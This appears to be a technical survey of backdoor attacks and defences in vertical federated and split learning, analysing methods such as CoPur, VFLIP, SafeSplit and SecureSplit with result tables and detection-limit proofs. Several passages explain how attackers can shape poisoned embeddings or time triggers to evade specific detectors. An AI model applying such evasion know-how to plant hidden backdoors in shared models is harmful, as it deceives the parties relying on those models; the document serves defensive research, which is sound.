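Any two people must therefore differ more in the honest parties' embeddings than in the corrupted ones. Suppose a pharmacy joins the insurer's system, and two applicants differ by 3 in the wearable maker's embedding and by 2 in each of the others. If the wearable maker is malicious, this pair meets the condition, because $2 + 2 > 3$. If two applicants differ only in the wearable maker's embedding, no method can tell from the honest embeddings which of them is applying. Such pairs are unavoidable when the parties' features are independent, because any activity record can then occur with any health record.

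For a real autoencoder, which reproduces clean embeddings only approximately, the paper proves a bound on the recovery error instead of exact recovery. *Supplemental Material for CoPur* also proves that, without an attack, the search returns the received embedding unchanged. The top model then receives the autoencoder's reconstruction of that embedding, the same kind of input it was trained on.

The table shows accuracy when one party carries out a targeted attack. NUS-WIDE contains images with text, divided among four parties, and ExtraSensory contains phone and watch measurements, divided among ten.

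| Data set | No defence | Manifold projection | CoPur |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | 4.5% | 81.3% | 83.7% |
| ExtraSensory | 40.4% | 53.6% | 79.0% |

On NUS-WIDE, simple projection did nearly as well. The ExtraSensory result is less certain, because the test used 465 samples from one person and the accuracy with projection had a standard deviation of 36 percentage points. In a separate test on ExtraSensory, the attackers reversed the sign of their embeddings and made them ten times larger. Accuracy stayed high with three malicious parties out of ten but fell noticeably with four, so the theoretical limit of one half is optimistic for real data.

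The insurer could not rely on the method's guarantees, because they assume no attacks during training. Liu, Xie and colleagues themselves expect a malicious party in VFL to attack during both training and prediction.

### How VFLIP works

VFLIP also uses an autoencoder, but a masked one. It receives a joint embedding with some parties' embeddings blanked out and learns to fill them in. The method has six steps.

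1. After training, the server takes the embeddings that every party sent in the last epoch and rescales them to a common mean and spread.
2. It trains the masked autoencoder on two tasks by turns. One is to predict a party's embedding from all the others, and the other is to predict it from just one other party.
3. For a new applicant, it predicts each party's embedding $h_i$ from each other party's embedding $h_j$. The anomaly score is the size of the error, $s_{j \to i} = \|\hat{h}_{j \to i} - h_i\|_2$.
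4. If the score is above a threshold $t_i$, party $i$ gets one vote against it.
5. If party $i$ has more than $N/2$ votes, the server flags it and blanks out its embedding.
6. The server feeds what remains into the autoencoder, which reconstructs all the parties' embeddings, and passes the result to the top model.

The server performs the last step for every applicant, even if it has flagged nobody, so the top model always works from reconstructed embeddings. It was trained on the originals, and this mismatch probably explains some of the loss of accuracy.

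The threshold is $t_i = \mu_i + \rho\sigma_i$, where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of all of party $i$'s scores on the training embeddings. Cho and colleagues set $\rho$ to 2 on four data sets and to 2.5 on the fifth.

Using one threshold for all comparisons with a party can make the test less sensitive. Suppose predictions of the wearable maker's embedding have a mean error of 10 when made from the pharmacy's embedding and 20 when made from the clinic's, both with a standard deviation of 1. The combined errors have a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of about 5.1, so with $\rho = 2$ the threshold is 25.2. A trigger would have to raise the pharmacy-based error from 10 to more than 25 to produce a vote. With a separate threshold for each pair of parties, the thresholds would be 12 and 22.

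### Counting votes with two, three and four parties

Suppose the wearable maker attaches its trigger to a high-risk applicant in the three-party system, and every comparison works as intended.

| Embedding under test | Predicted from wearable maker | Predicted from clinic | Predicted from pharmacy | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearable maker (triggered) | – | Above threshold | Above threshold | 2 |
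| Clinic | Above threshold | – | Below | 1 |
| Pharmacy | Above threshold | Below | – | 1 |

Each honest party gets one vote against it because the autoencoder predicts its embedding from a false one. The server flags a party when it has more than 1.5 votes, so only the wearable maker is flagged.

In the insurer's original two-client system, VFLIP can never flag the wearable maker or the clinic, because each can get at most one vote and the rule requires more than one. This is consistent with the paper's assumption that fewer than half of the parties are malicious, which means none when there are only two. Allowing a flag at exactly half of the votes would not help, because both parties would often get one vote and the server would blank out both embeddings. The autoencoder would then have no information about the applicant, so the top model would make the same prediction for every such applicant.

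Adding an uninformative party can make detection worse. If a supermarket joins as the fourth party, the server needs more than two votes to flag the wearable maker. Only three are available, so the comparisons with all three honest parties must exceed the threshold. If shopping records are nearly unrelated to physical activity, the comparison with the supermarket may not, so the wearable maker gets only two votes against it and goes undetected.

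For the next table, we assume that each honest party's comparison with an attacker exceeds the threshold 90% of the time, independently of the others, and that comparisons between attackers never do.

| Parties | Malicious parties | Votes needed | Honest parties | Chance of flagging a given attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 81% |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 95% |
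| 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 59% |

In practice, a large trigger would tend to push all the comparisons over the threshold together, bringing every figure except the first closer to 90%. But with three attackers among eight parties, a single comparison that stays below the threshold is still enough to prevent a flag.

Zhao and colleagues report that VFLIP detected triggers well on a vehicle data set with two parties. The published rule makes this impossible, so their implementation probably counts votes differently.

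### VFLIP's own results

Cho and colleagues tested VFLIP on five data sets against VILLAIN and the BadVFL attack by Xuan and colleagues. They report that VFLIP lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 84.4% to 7.57%. Their individual results for a single attacker average 79.3% without a defence and 7.3% with it, so the overall averages must include other tests.

The table gives the results for VILLAIN when the attackers know the labels. They had a poisoning budget of 50% and started poisoning after the fifth epoch. The first four columns of results are for one attacker among four parties, and the last is for three attackers among eight.

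| Data set | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, VFLIP | ASR, no defence | ASR, VFLIP | ASR, VFLIP, three attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.5% | 73.9% | 99.8% | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| CINIC-10 | 62.4% | 61.1% | 100.0% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| ImageNette | 72.3% | 69.3% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| NUS-WIDE | 82.4% | 80.5% | 100.0% | 6.3% | 7.9% |
| Bank Marketing | 93.7% | 90.9% | 100.0% | 9.4% | 17.1% |

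With one attacker using BadVFL, the attack success rate under VFLIP was between 4% and 13%. The four general-purpose defences that Cho and colleagues compared it with mostly failed. Against VILLAIN on CIFAR-10, the best of the four was a training method that adds noise to gradients, and it left an attack success rate of 64%.

VFLIP was least effective on Bank Marketing and NUS-WIDE, where the parties' data are not just parts of one image. Weaker correlation between the parties could explain this. But Bank Marketing also has only two classes, so any wrong prediction for a triggered customer from the non-target class counts as a success for the attacker.

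Cho and colleagues give no true or false positive rates, so these results don't show how often the server flagged the right party. In their plot of anomaly scores, most triggered embeddings are clearly separate from clean ones, with a slight overlap. They also don't report utility recovery, so the model may still have misclassified many triggered samples.

The defence worked across a wide range of trigger sizes, including small triggers whose anomaly scores might not reach the threshold. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the final reconstruction, which can remove part of a trigger even when the server has flagged no party. This is plausible, but small triggers also tend to make weaker attacks, which may explain some of the result.

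When the autoencoder was trained only to predict one party's embedding from all the others, accuracy on ImageNette fell to between 25% and 41%, compared with 70% to 73% for the complete method. The anomaly scores depend on predictions from a single party's embedding, which this version was never trained to make. Training only on one-to-one predictions worked nearly as well as training on both tasks in most tests. However, when the attacker knew the labels, BadVFL had an attack success rate of 10.8% on ImageNette, compared with 1.3% after training on both tasks.

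VFLIP also remained effective when the poisoning budget rose from 10% to 90%. At 90%, the autoencoder would learn to predict the trigger for nearly every low-risk customer, so it could flag a genuine low-risk applicant who lacked the trigger. It would then replace the applicant's wearable embedding with one typical of low-risk customers, including the trigger, and the top model would still classify the applicant correctly. For a high-risk applicant with the trigger, the replacement would be typical of high-risk customers, so the attack would fail.

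### Attacks that begin only at prediction

Comparing the parties' embeddings can also work against an attacker who never poisoned the training data. In *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party*, by Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), a single party with only 10% of the features succeeded close to 90% of the time in attacking a model with two classes. The attacks manipulate predictions directly, and the researchers also tried adding data poisoning to help attackers who hold few features.

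In *RIP*, Cho, Han and colleagues (2024) adapted VFLIP's masked autoencoder to defend against attacks at prediction. In one of these, LR-BA, the attacker sends an embedding that resembles that of a genuine member of the target class. CoPur was vulnerable to this attack in most of their tests, while the masked autoencoder was not. They suggest that CoPur fails because the false embedding lies close to the set of embeddings that its autoencoder accepts.

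VFLIP's masking probably matters because it means the embedding has to be predicted from another party's data. CoPur's autoencoder receives the embedding it is meant to reconstruct, so it may be able to copy a realistic false embedding even if it is inconsistent with the other parties' embeddings. With VFLIP, accuracy under attack was 18 times higher on average than without a defence, but this average ratio can be large mainly because some attacks left the undefended model with almost no correct predictions. The method again requires fewer than half of the parties to be malicious, so it cannot help when there are only two parties.

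### Comparing predicted classes

VFLMonitor, a 2025 defence against hijacking by one party, compares classes instead of vectors. According to Zhao and colleagues, it uses the $k$ most likely classes for each party, and the best $k$ depends on the data set. Comparing classes avoids predicting hundreds of coordinates, but each party's data must be informative enough to indicate the right class.

Suppose there are ten risk bands, and each party's embedding alone puts the correct band first 60% of the time. If two honest parties make independent mistakes, spread evenly over the other bands, their first choices disagree for about 62% of genuine applicants. A server that compared only first choices and treated every disagreement as an attack would raise far too many false alarms. Comparing each party's top $k$ bands reduces false alarms, because longer lists overlap more often, but it makes it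 easier for a triggered embedding to pass. With $k = 10$, every list contains all ten bands, so the lists always match. If the insurer has only two classes, "accept" and "reject", then $k = 1$ is the only useful choice.

*General test-time backdoor detection in split neural network-based vertical federated learning* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes two scores, Class Activation Probability and Class Activation Contribution, for use at prediction. Together they estimate how likely a sample is to carry a trigger from its connection to the target class and from differences in how the model responds to clean and triggered samples. The method seems to test the model's response more than it compares parties directly, so it may depend less on correlated features. Yuan and colleagues report high detection accuracy on tables and images. BVBench includes the method as GBD.

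Zhao and colleagues argue that VFLIP, VFLMonitor and GBD all rely, explicitly or implicitly, on clean reference embeddings. This is somewhat too strong for VFLIP, because Cho and colleagues trained its autoencoder on poisoned embeddings. But VFLIP does require that the trigger rarely appear with samples from other classes in the last epoch. An attacker who knows this can deliberately add the trigger to such samples in that epoch, though doing so somewhat weakens its own backdoor.

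## Split learning in which clients hold different samples

The insurer can check the wearable maker's embedding against the clinic's only because both describe the same customer. In another common form of split learning, the clients have different customers but record the same features about them. Suppose ten clinics in different towns want to train one model on their health records. Each has complete records of its own patients, and no other party has data on them. The clinics lack the computing power to train a large network, so a server runs most of it.

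### Training in turns

The clinics usually train one after another. The first clinic uses its own records to train with the server, then passes its part of the network to the second, which continues from there. After the tenth clinic's turn, a new round begins.

*Dullahan* (2024) distinguishes two versions of split learning by who has the labels. In the label-sharing version, clients send their labels to the server, which computes the loss. In the other, clients keep the labels and compute the loss themselves, usually with a U-shaped design that splits the network into a head, a backbone and a tail and has four stages in each training step.

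1. The clinic runs a batch of records through the head and sends the resulting embeddings to the server.
2. The server runs them through the backbone and sends the output back.
3. The clinic runs that output through the tail and compares the predictions with its labels.
4. The gradients travel back from the tail through the backbone to the head, and the clinic and the server update their own parts.

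The backbone is usually by far the largest part of the network. In the main experiments in *SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025), it contains 99.9% of the network's 11 million parameters.

An attacker has more freedom here than in VFL. A malicious clinic controls its own labels, so it can carry out a dirty-label attack. It can also manipulate the loss, the gradients it sends to the server, and the head and tail it passes on.

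However, the attacker doesn't take part in the other clinics' predictions, so to affect them it needs a trigger that appears in their data. One of the backdoors in the SafeSplit experiments makes the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds, and any client's data could include such pictures. The backdoor also has to survive the honest clients' training, which may partly undo it. But honest clients can also spread it, because each starts from the previous client's model.

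### What the server can compare

All ten clinics use nearly the same head on the same kinds of features, so each coordinate means much the same thing in every clinic's embeddings. The server can therefore compare the clinics' embeddings directly and see small shifts in their averages.

In the 512-dimension example, suppose each clinic sends 5,000 embeddings and one clinic adds the trigger of length 4 to a fifth of them. The norm test would miss nearly all of these embeddings individually. But the trigger moves the clinic's average by 0.8, while the average of an honest clinic with the same mix of patients would typically be about 0.3 from the true average.

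Honest clinics can also look suspicious because their patients differ. Suppose the average embedding of heart patients is 6 away from the average of all patients. If 40% of a clinic's patients come from its heart unit and the rest are a typical mix, its average moves by $0.4 \times 6 = 2.4$, which makes this honest clinic look three times as suspicious as the attacker.

The server also lacks the evidence that other tests need. VFLIP and CoPur can't compare different parties' embeddings of the same patient, because each patient's data comes from only one clinic. In the U-shaped version, the server has no labels either, so it can't use SCAn, *ProtoGuard-SL* or any other test that examines one class at a time. It could use these tests in the label-sharing version, where the retraining check from activation clustering would also be more reliable than in VFL, because a relabelled patient still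 has the features of the original class.

A poisoned sample may have a normal embedding. If a malicious client labels a car in front of stripes as a bird, the head produces the same embedding as it would for an honest client with the same picture. Only the label is false, and in the U-shaped version the server never receives it. The server can, however, observe the label's effect on the gradients, and therefore on its own backbone.

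### How SafeSplit inspects the backbone

SafeSplit examines how the backbone changed during each client's turn. Rieger and colleagues argue that the server must use model updates because it cannot inspect the training data, and that it should not see the head or tail because of privacy. The backbone is also harder to tamper with, because a client can change it only through the gradients it sends during training, whereas it could replace its head or tail after a check.

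In ordinary federated learning, the server can wait until every client has finished and then discard the suspicious updates. In split learning, clients train the backbone in turn, so if one client plants a backdoor, the clients after it build on the compromised backbone, and the server would have to discard their work too. SafeSplit therefore checks the backbone after every turn.

The server keeps the backbones from the last $N$ turns, where $N$ is the number of clients, and gives each one two scores. For the frequency score, it takes the change during turn $t$, $B_t - B_{t-1}$, and applies a discrete cosine transform. This rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. A change of $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ to four neighbouring weights consists entirely of the lowest frequency, while $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ is mostly the highest. The server keeps only the low frequencies, $S_t$, and adds up the distances to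 the most similar turns:

$$E_t = \sum_{i \in M(t)} \|S_t - S_i\|_2,$$

where $M(t)$ contains the $N/2 + 1$ nearest turns. As in Krum, using only near neighbours stops an attacker from raising an honest client's score by submitting an extreme update.

Rieger and colleagues expect a backdoor to show up in the low frequencies because these change most when a network learns new behaviour. This explanation is somewhat doubtful, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Reordering them along with their connections would change the transform's output but not what the network computes. The transform also preserves distances, so keeping all frequencies would give the same score as using the raw updates, and any benefit must come from discarding the high frequencies.

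The rotational score measures how far the backbone turns, treating its parameters as one long vector. The angle between two successive backbones is

$$\theta(t) = \arccos\left(\frac{B_t \cdot B_{t-1}}{\|B_t\|\,\|B_{t-1}\|}\right).$$

The server then calculates how quickly this angle changes from turn to turn, and divides by $2\pi$, which has no effect on the ranking. (The full algorithm uses the angles between all the stored backbones.)

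Under its formula, this score can change with the size of an update, although Rieger and colleagues say it is robust to size, for instance when a client uses a higher learning rate. If the backbone has length 10 and the update has length 1 at right angles to it, the angle is 5.7 degrees. Doubling the update's length raises the angle to 11.3 degrees.

A backbone passes if it is among the $N/2 + 1$ lowest on both scores, which means the lowest six when there are ten clinics. The server picks the most recent backbone that passes, and the next client starts from it.

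| Turn | Frequency rank | Rotational rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 10 | 8 | 4 | Fails |
| Clinic 9 | 3 | 7 | Fails |
| Clinic 8 | 5 | 2 | Passes |

The first clinic then begins the new round with the backbone, head and tail from the end of clinic 8's turn. The server discards the work of clinics 9 and 10 but doesn't ban them, so a wrongly rejected clinic gets another chance in the next round.

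This rule passes at most six of the ten backbones, even if every clinic is honest. If the newest backbone were equally likely to have any rank, the server would discard at least 40% of honest turns. Rieger and colleagues report that the method excludes honest clients only occasionally, which would require the newest backbone to score lower than most. It may, since updates tend to shrink as training converges.

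### SafeSplit's results

In the standard set-up, two of ten clients were malicious. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) and then ordinary accuracy, both in per cent.

| Data set and trigger | No defence | SafeSplit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, striped background | 59.3 / 66.6 | 0.0 / 62.7 |
| CIFAR-10, coloured rectangle | 100.0 / 66.6 | 0.3 / 66.4 |
| MNIST, rectangle | 86.2 / 98.7 | 0.0 / 98.8 |
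| Fashion-MNIST, rectangle | 79.8 / 83.0 | 3.4 / 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100, rectangle | 93.3 / 76.8 | 0.1 / 76.5 |
| Traffic signs, rectangle | 30.0 / 58.0 | 0.6 / 63.7 |

Without an attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 50 rounds was 69.3% with no defence and 66.6% with SafeSplit. Krum and two other defences from federated learning, adapted where necessary, did not stop the attack.

Some tests gave clients different data by assigning each a main class. In the most uneven test, each client drew 40% of its images from its main class and the rest from all ten classes. The attack success rate was still zero, and accuracy fell from 59.5% to 57.5%. But every client's data were skewed to the same degree, so no honest client was much more unusual than the others. A heart clinic among nine general clinics would be a harder case, because the server might reject it in every round and the model would learn little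 from its patients.

Rieger and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence and trained their models to keep one or both scores low. The ASR stayed at zero, even when the attacker could see the server's backbone, which a real client could not. Another attacker tried to confine the backdoor to the tail, which the server cannot inspect, and failed even without a defence. That result may depend on the size of the tail, which has only 5,130 parameters in the main CIFAR-10 experiments. Another network in the paper has a tail of 4.2 million parameters, almost a third of the network's total.

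*ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025), a later defence with several of the same authors, does inspect the clients' parts. Each client checks recent versions of the head and tail, including its own, in the frequency domain and removes the most suspicious one. The client then gives a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the check correctly, without revealing the parameters. Sheybani and colleagues report an ASR below 6%, with less than ten seconds of overhead for client parts with a million parameters. Unlike SafeSplit, ZORRO does not assume that most clients are honest.

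### Filtering embeddings in the same arrangement

Dou and colleagues adapted SecureSplit, their embedding filter, to U-shaped training and compared it with SafeSplit. The server filters the embeddings from the head before they enter the backbone. As before, two of the ten clients were malicious. The table gives the ASR, followed by accuracy.

| Data set | No defence | SafeSplit | SecureSplit |
|---|---|---|---|
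| CIFAR-10 | 0.94 / 0.67 | 0.32 / 0.66 | 0.04 / 0.68 |
| ImageNette | 0.72 / 0.62 | 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.06 / 0.64 |
| MNIST | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.23 / 0.97 | 0.05 / 0.98 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.87 / 0.65 | 0.27 / 0.60 | 0.08 / 0.67 |

SecureSplit did better on every data set, but Dou and colleagues, who designed it, ran the comparison, and their results for SafeSplit are far worse than the original ones. On MNIST, the ASR under SafeSplit was 23% in their test and zero in the original paper. On CIFAR-10, SafeSplit did only slightly better than HDBSCAN, at 0.39. Dou and colleagues say they followed SafeSplit's configuration and attack, but they don't say which trigger they used. Without a defense, their ASR on CIFAR-10 was 94%, which is between the original figures for the two triggers.

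It's also hard to see why the embedding filter works so well here. SecureSplit assumes most embeddings are clean and keeps those closest to the median. When clients train in turn, every embedding in a batch comes from the same client. In SafeSplit's main test with the striped background, 75% of a malicious client's data appears to have been poisoned, since the results are identical to those listed for that rate. At that rate, a median filter on a malicious client's batch would tend to keep the poisoned samples and remove the clean ones. Dou and colleagues may have used a lower rate, but they do not report the rate for this test.

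The filter does not cover the labels or the gradients either. A malicious client could send ordinary embeddings, pass the filter, and then compute its loss with false labels. The comparison does not include such an attack, so its results don't show that filtering embeddings can replace checks on the backbone.

Dou and colleagues also report an ASR of 0.38 for VFLIP on CIFAR-10. VFLIP compares several parties' embeddings of the same sample, and they do not explain how they adapted it to clients that hold different samples.

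### When the server is the attacker

SafeSplit and SecureSplit both assume an honest server. Inspecting embeddings doesn't help against a malicious server, because the server is the party that receives them. An honest client has to look for evidence in the gradients the server sends back.

Early results suggested that such attacks were difficult. In *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023) tested two methods for a malicious server that had the labels and worked with honest clients. One reached an ASR of 100% on MNIST but mostly failed on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although a few runs approached 79%. The other had an ASR close to zero in most tests.

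Tajalli and colleagues explain that the clients' part of the network is never exposed to the trigger during training, so it doesn't learn to pass the trigger on to the server's part. MNIST images may be simple enough for the pattern to reach the server's part anyway. Even on MNIST, the attack needed a large trigger of 8 by 8 pixels. With a 4 by 4 trigger, the best ASR was 30%.

Later attacks did better. *Chronic Poisoning* (2024) reports success rates above 90% on all three data sets. In *IBAS*, Xi, Peng and Tang (2025) ran that attack on CIFAR-10 and found success rates between 84% and 100%. However, ordinary accuracy fell to between 10% and 57%, which a client would probably notice.

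Xi and colleagues propose an attack that they claim clients cannot detect. Their main evidence is ordinary accuracy, which was 87.2% without the attack and between 84.2% and 86.3% with it, depending on the trigger. The attack success rate was between 78% and 99%. They also point out that the attack still works when the server alters only one embedding in 128.

Xi and colleagues argue that existing detectors would miss the attack, but they did not test any. In one of these detectors, SplitGuard, the client deliberately sends some false labels and checks whether the gradients react as they would in normal training. Xi and colleagues expect their attack to pass this check because the server is still training a classifier. The small loss of accuracy makes the attack hard to notice, especially since a client has no unattacked model for comparison. But they did not measure how the attack changes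 the gradients, which a client would use to detect it.

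## What poisoning constrained to look normal can and cannot hide

Few of the attacks described so far were designed to pass the tests that the insurer might run. A wearable maker that expects such tests can choose triggered embeddings that resemble clean ones, though this usually weakens the backdoor. How well this hides the backdoor depends on which features of the clean embeddings the maker imitates. The triggered embeddings must still differ from clean ones in some way, or the backdoor could not change the top model's predictions.

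### Four kinds of constraint

Let $P$ be the distribution of clean embeddings and $Q$ the distribution of triggered ones. Poisoning is regularised if the attacker tries to plant a backdoor while keeping some measure of the difference between the two within a tolerance:

$$D(Q, P) \le \varepsilon.$$

The definition leaves open what $D$ measures and which clean embeddings $P$ describes. Both choices matter for detection.

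The weakest constraint limits only the trigger's size, for example by keeping every triggered embedding's norm within the normal range. Tests of size then lose most of their power. But if the embeddings of 500 low-risk customers all contain the same small shift, a spectral test within the class may still find it, and if the embeddings are all the same vector, a search for duplicates finds them whatever the vector's length. Only two of the nine attacks that Zhao and colleagues review, VILLAIN and the attack by He and colleagues, constrain the embeddings. Both limit size, and neither limit was enough to hide the triggered embeddings.

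An attacker can also match overall statistics, such as the mean and covariance of all its embeddings. In the 512-dimension example, triggered embeddings with each coordinate set randomly to 1 or −1 would have the same mean and variance as clean ones. A spectral test, which compares variances, would find nothing, but a histogram of any single coordinate would show two spikes. Even matching the full overall distribution doesn't hide poison from a test within each class. If the wearable maker replaced the embeddings of 500 low-risk customers with those of random customers, its embeddings as a whole would look almost normal. But with ten equal classes, about 450 of the 500 replacements would come from customers who aren't low-risk.

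A stricter attacker matches the distribution of embeddings within the target class, so that $Q(e_1) = P(e_1 \mid y = t)$. This defeats every test that uses only the wearable maker's embeddings and the labels, including SCAn and the class-wise spectral test. Comparing those embeddings with the clinic's can still reveal the attack. For example, the fittest low-risk customers may also have the best health records, and the wearable maker breaks this correlation if it sends an embedding typical of some other low-risk customer. The BadVFL attack by Naseri and colleagues doesn't meet the stricter constraint, because its triggered samples keep their source-class labels.

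The strictest constraint on poisoning is to match the joint distribution across parties, $Q(e_1, e_2) = P(e_1, e_2 \mid y = t)$. No test of embeddings and labels can detect poisoning that meets this constraint in training. The wearable maker can't see the clinic's embeddings, so it would struggle to meet the constraint unless it left its own customers' data largely intact. At prediction time, it can't meet the constraint for a high-risk applicant, because the clinic still sends that applicant's real embedding.

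| What the attacker matches | Tests that lose power | Tests that can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Norm, largest coordinate | Duplicate search, spectral and cluster tests within a class, comparison across parties |
| Overall mean and covariance | Spectral test on all classes together | Tests of shape, tests within a class, comparison across parties |
| Distribution within the target class | All tests of this client's training embeddings and labels | Comparison across parties |
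| Joint distribution within the target class | All tests of training embeddings and labels | Comparison across parties at prediction |

The last column lists what remains possible in principle. A small enough trigger can still escape a test that the trigger's designers never considered, because the test has too few samples to detect it.

### The most that any test can achieve

Every test, however complicated, divides the possible joint embeddings into those it flags and those it does not. If $A$ is the set it flags, its true positive rate (TPR) is $Q(A)$ and its false positive rate (FPR) is $P(A)$. Therefore

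$$\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} = Q(A) - P(A) \le \sup_B |Q(B) - P(B)| = d(P, Q).$$

The quantity on the right is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The same limit applies to randomized tests, because their rates are averages over the rates of deterministic tests.

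If the distance $d$ is 0.10, a test with a 1% FPR can catch at most 11% of triggered embeddings. The ROC-AUC is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} + d - \tfrac{1}{2}d^2$, or about 0.60 here.

The distance describes how well the best possible test performs, and the insurer could design that test only if it knew both distributions. A particular test can do much worse, even when the distance is large. In the 512-dimension example, the distance is about 0.95, but the norm test has a TPR of 3.5% at a 1% FPR, a difference of 0.025.

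### The top model as a test

The insurer already runs one test that separates the two distributions well. Its top model takes a joint embedding and either assigns it to the target class or does not. Suppose the attack success rate (ASR) is 0.90 on triggered applicants from other classes, and the model wrongly assigns 2% of clean applicants from those classes to the target class. If the insurer treated every "low risk" answer as an alarm, the TPR would be 0.90 and the FPR 0.02. The distance between triggered and clean joint embeddings of these applicants is therefore at least

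$$0.90 - 0.02 = 0.88.$$

Whatever constraint the attacker uses, a working attack must leave some difference between triggered and clean high-risk applicants in the parties' combined embeddings. If the two groups were indistinguishable there, they would get the same predictions and the trigger would have no effect.

The alarm is useless in practice because it also goes off for genuine low-risk applicants, so acting on it would mean rejecting everyone the model approves. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 100 are genuinely low-risk and ten carry a trigger. If the model correctly classifies 95% of the genuine low-risk applicants, the insurer gets 95 false alarms from them, about 18 false alarms from the other clean applicants, and nine true alarms.

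The minimum distance falls as the comparison group includes more genuine members of the target class. The table uses the same rates throughout.

| Clean embeddings used for comparison | Share assigned to the target class | Distance is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from other classes | 2% | 0.88 |
| All applicants, a tenth of them low-risk | 11.3% | 0.79 |
| All applicants, half of them low-risk | 48.5% | 0.42 |
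| Low-risk applicants only | 95% | 0.05 |

The insurer could use the first row only if it already knew which applicants are not low-risk, which is what it wants the model to predict. The last row comes from the opposite test, which flags every applicant the model does not assign to the target class. This test separates the two groups slightly because the attack fails 10% of the time, while the model misses only 5% of genuine low-risk applicants.

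The same calculation shows how an experiment could make a detector look better than it is. If the researchers took all their clean test samples from classes other than the target, using the model's own answer as the detection score would give a ROC-AUC of $(1 + 0.88)/2 = 0.94$. A detector has to beat this figure to show that it adds anything, and it should also be tested on clean samples from the target class.

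The limit of 0.88 also applies only to the joint embeddings. If the insurer inspects only the wearable maker's embedding, it discards information, so the two distributions can be much closer together.

### Why this says nothing about the training data

In training, the wearable maker puts its trigger on customers who really are low-risk, so the top model learns to assign them to the same class as clean low-risk customers. If it does so for 99% of the triggered customers and 97% of the clean ones, these rates guarantee a distance of only 0.02 between the two groups. So although this calculation guarantees a difference at prediction, it guarantees almost none among the training samples.

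A weaker guarantee applies to everything the wearable maker sends during training, taken as one record. This is reasoning from the definitions rather than a published theorem. Suppose the maker's manipulated embeddings at prediction would succeed 50% of the time against a cleanly trained model and 90% of the time against the poisoned one. Training a model on a record and then attacking it is itself a test of whether the record is poisoned, so the distributions of clean and poisoned records must be at least 0.40 apart in total variation distance.

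The insurer can't run this test because it doesn't know which embeddings the attacker will send. The difference between the records may also be spread across many customers. If the wearable maker poisons 500 customers independently, the distance between the records is at most 500 times the distance for one customer. Each customer's distance could then be as low as $0.40/500 = 0.0008$, far too low to identify that customer as poisoned.

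Known attacks are far above this minimum. For instance, a shift of four standard deviations gives each poisoned customer a distance of about 0.95. The theory allows attacks that are much harder to detect, but it doesn't show that a client who knows little about the labels and doesn't control the top model could build one. Zhao and colleagues found that effective attacks were easy to detect, but they also leave open whether a better trade-off is possible.

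### An embedding that looks like the target class

In the extreme case of this constraint, the wearable maker sends an embedding for a high-risk applicant that is drawn from the distribution of embeddings for ordinary low-risk applicants. The following argument is again from first principles, not a published theorem.

The attacker does not need to poison the training data, because the top model has already learned from honest training to associate such embeddings with low risk. If the data is clean, no test of it will find a trace of the attack. If the attacker did send such embeddings for low-risk customers during training, the embeddings would still match the class when examined alone. The only possible trace would be a break in their usual relationship to the clinic's embeddings.

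Whether the attack works depends on how far the top model relies on the wearable maker. Suppose there are two equally common classes, high-risk and low-risk, and that the two clients' embeddings are independent within each class. The best top model then adds up the evidence from both. Let $w$ be the wearable maker's share of that evidence, measured by the squared separation between the classes. If the evidence is normally distributed and the model makes errors on 2.3% of clean applicants, the attack succeeds with probability

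$$\Phi(4w - 2),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The insurer can still check whether the two clients' embeddings conflict, for example with a simple rule that flags an applicant when the wearable embedding alone indicates low risk but the clinic's alone indicates high risk.

| Wearable maker's share of the evidence | Attack succeeds | TPR of the rule | FPR of the rule |
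|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 72% | 14% |
| 25% | 16% | 81% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 85% | 7% |
| 75% | 84% | 81% | 9% |
| 90% | 95% | 72% | 14% |

The clinic's record usually outweighs the false embedding when the wearable maker supplies a quarter of the evidence. At 90%, the attack nearly always works, and the clinic's embedding contains too little information to contradict the false one reliably. Even in the 75% row, 1,000 applicants, ten of them fraudulent, would produce about eight true alarms and 93 false ones.

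An attacker who wants a higher success rate than its share of the evidence allows has to change what the top model learns. It can try to make the model rely more on its embeddings in general, as VILLAIN does according to Cho and colleagues, or it can teach the model to give extra weight to a particular trigger. If it teaches a trigger, the joint distribution of the triggered embeddings and the other parties' embeddings must differ from the one for ordinary low-risk embeddings, because training on an identical distribution would produce the same model as no attack. An attack that leaves no trace in the training data can therefore have no more influence than an honest client would have had.

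### Does a backdoor have to leave a separate cluster?

In ordinary networks, tests that look for clusters assume that clean and poisoned samples form separate groups in a hidden layer, a property called latent separability. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that finding backdoored samples is not well defined without some assumption about the data or the attack, because a trigger otherwise can't be distinguished from an unusual but genuine feature.

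*Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) showed that an attacker who controls the entire training process can remove much of the separation between clean and triggered images. Tan and Shokri trained the network to classify images while also making the two kinds hard to tell apart in a hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, with a white square on 5% of the training images, filtering by spectral signatures reduced the ASR of an ordinary backdoor to 1.5%, but the ASR of the constrained backdoor was still 97.3%. With activation clustering, the figures were 1.9% and 96.2%.

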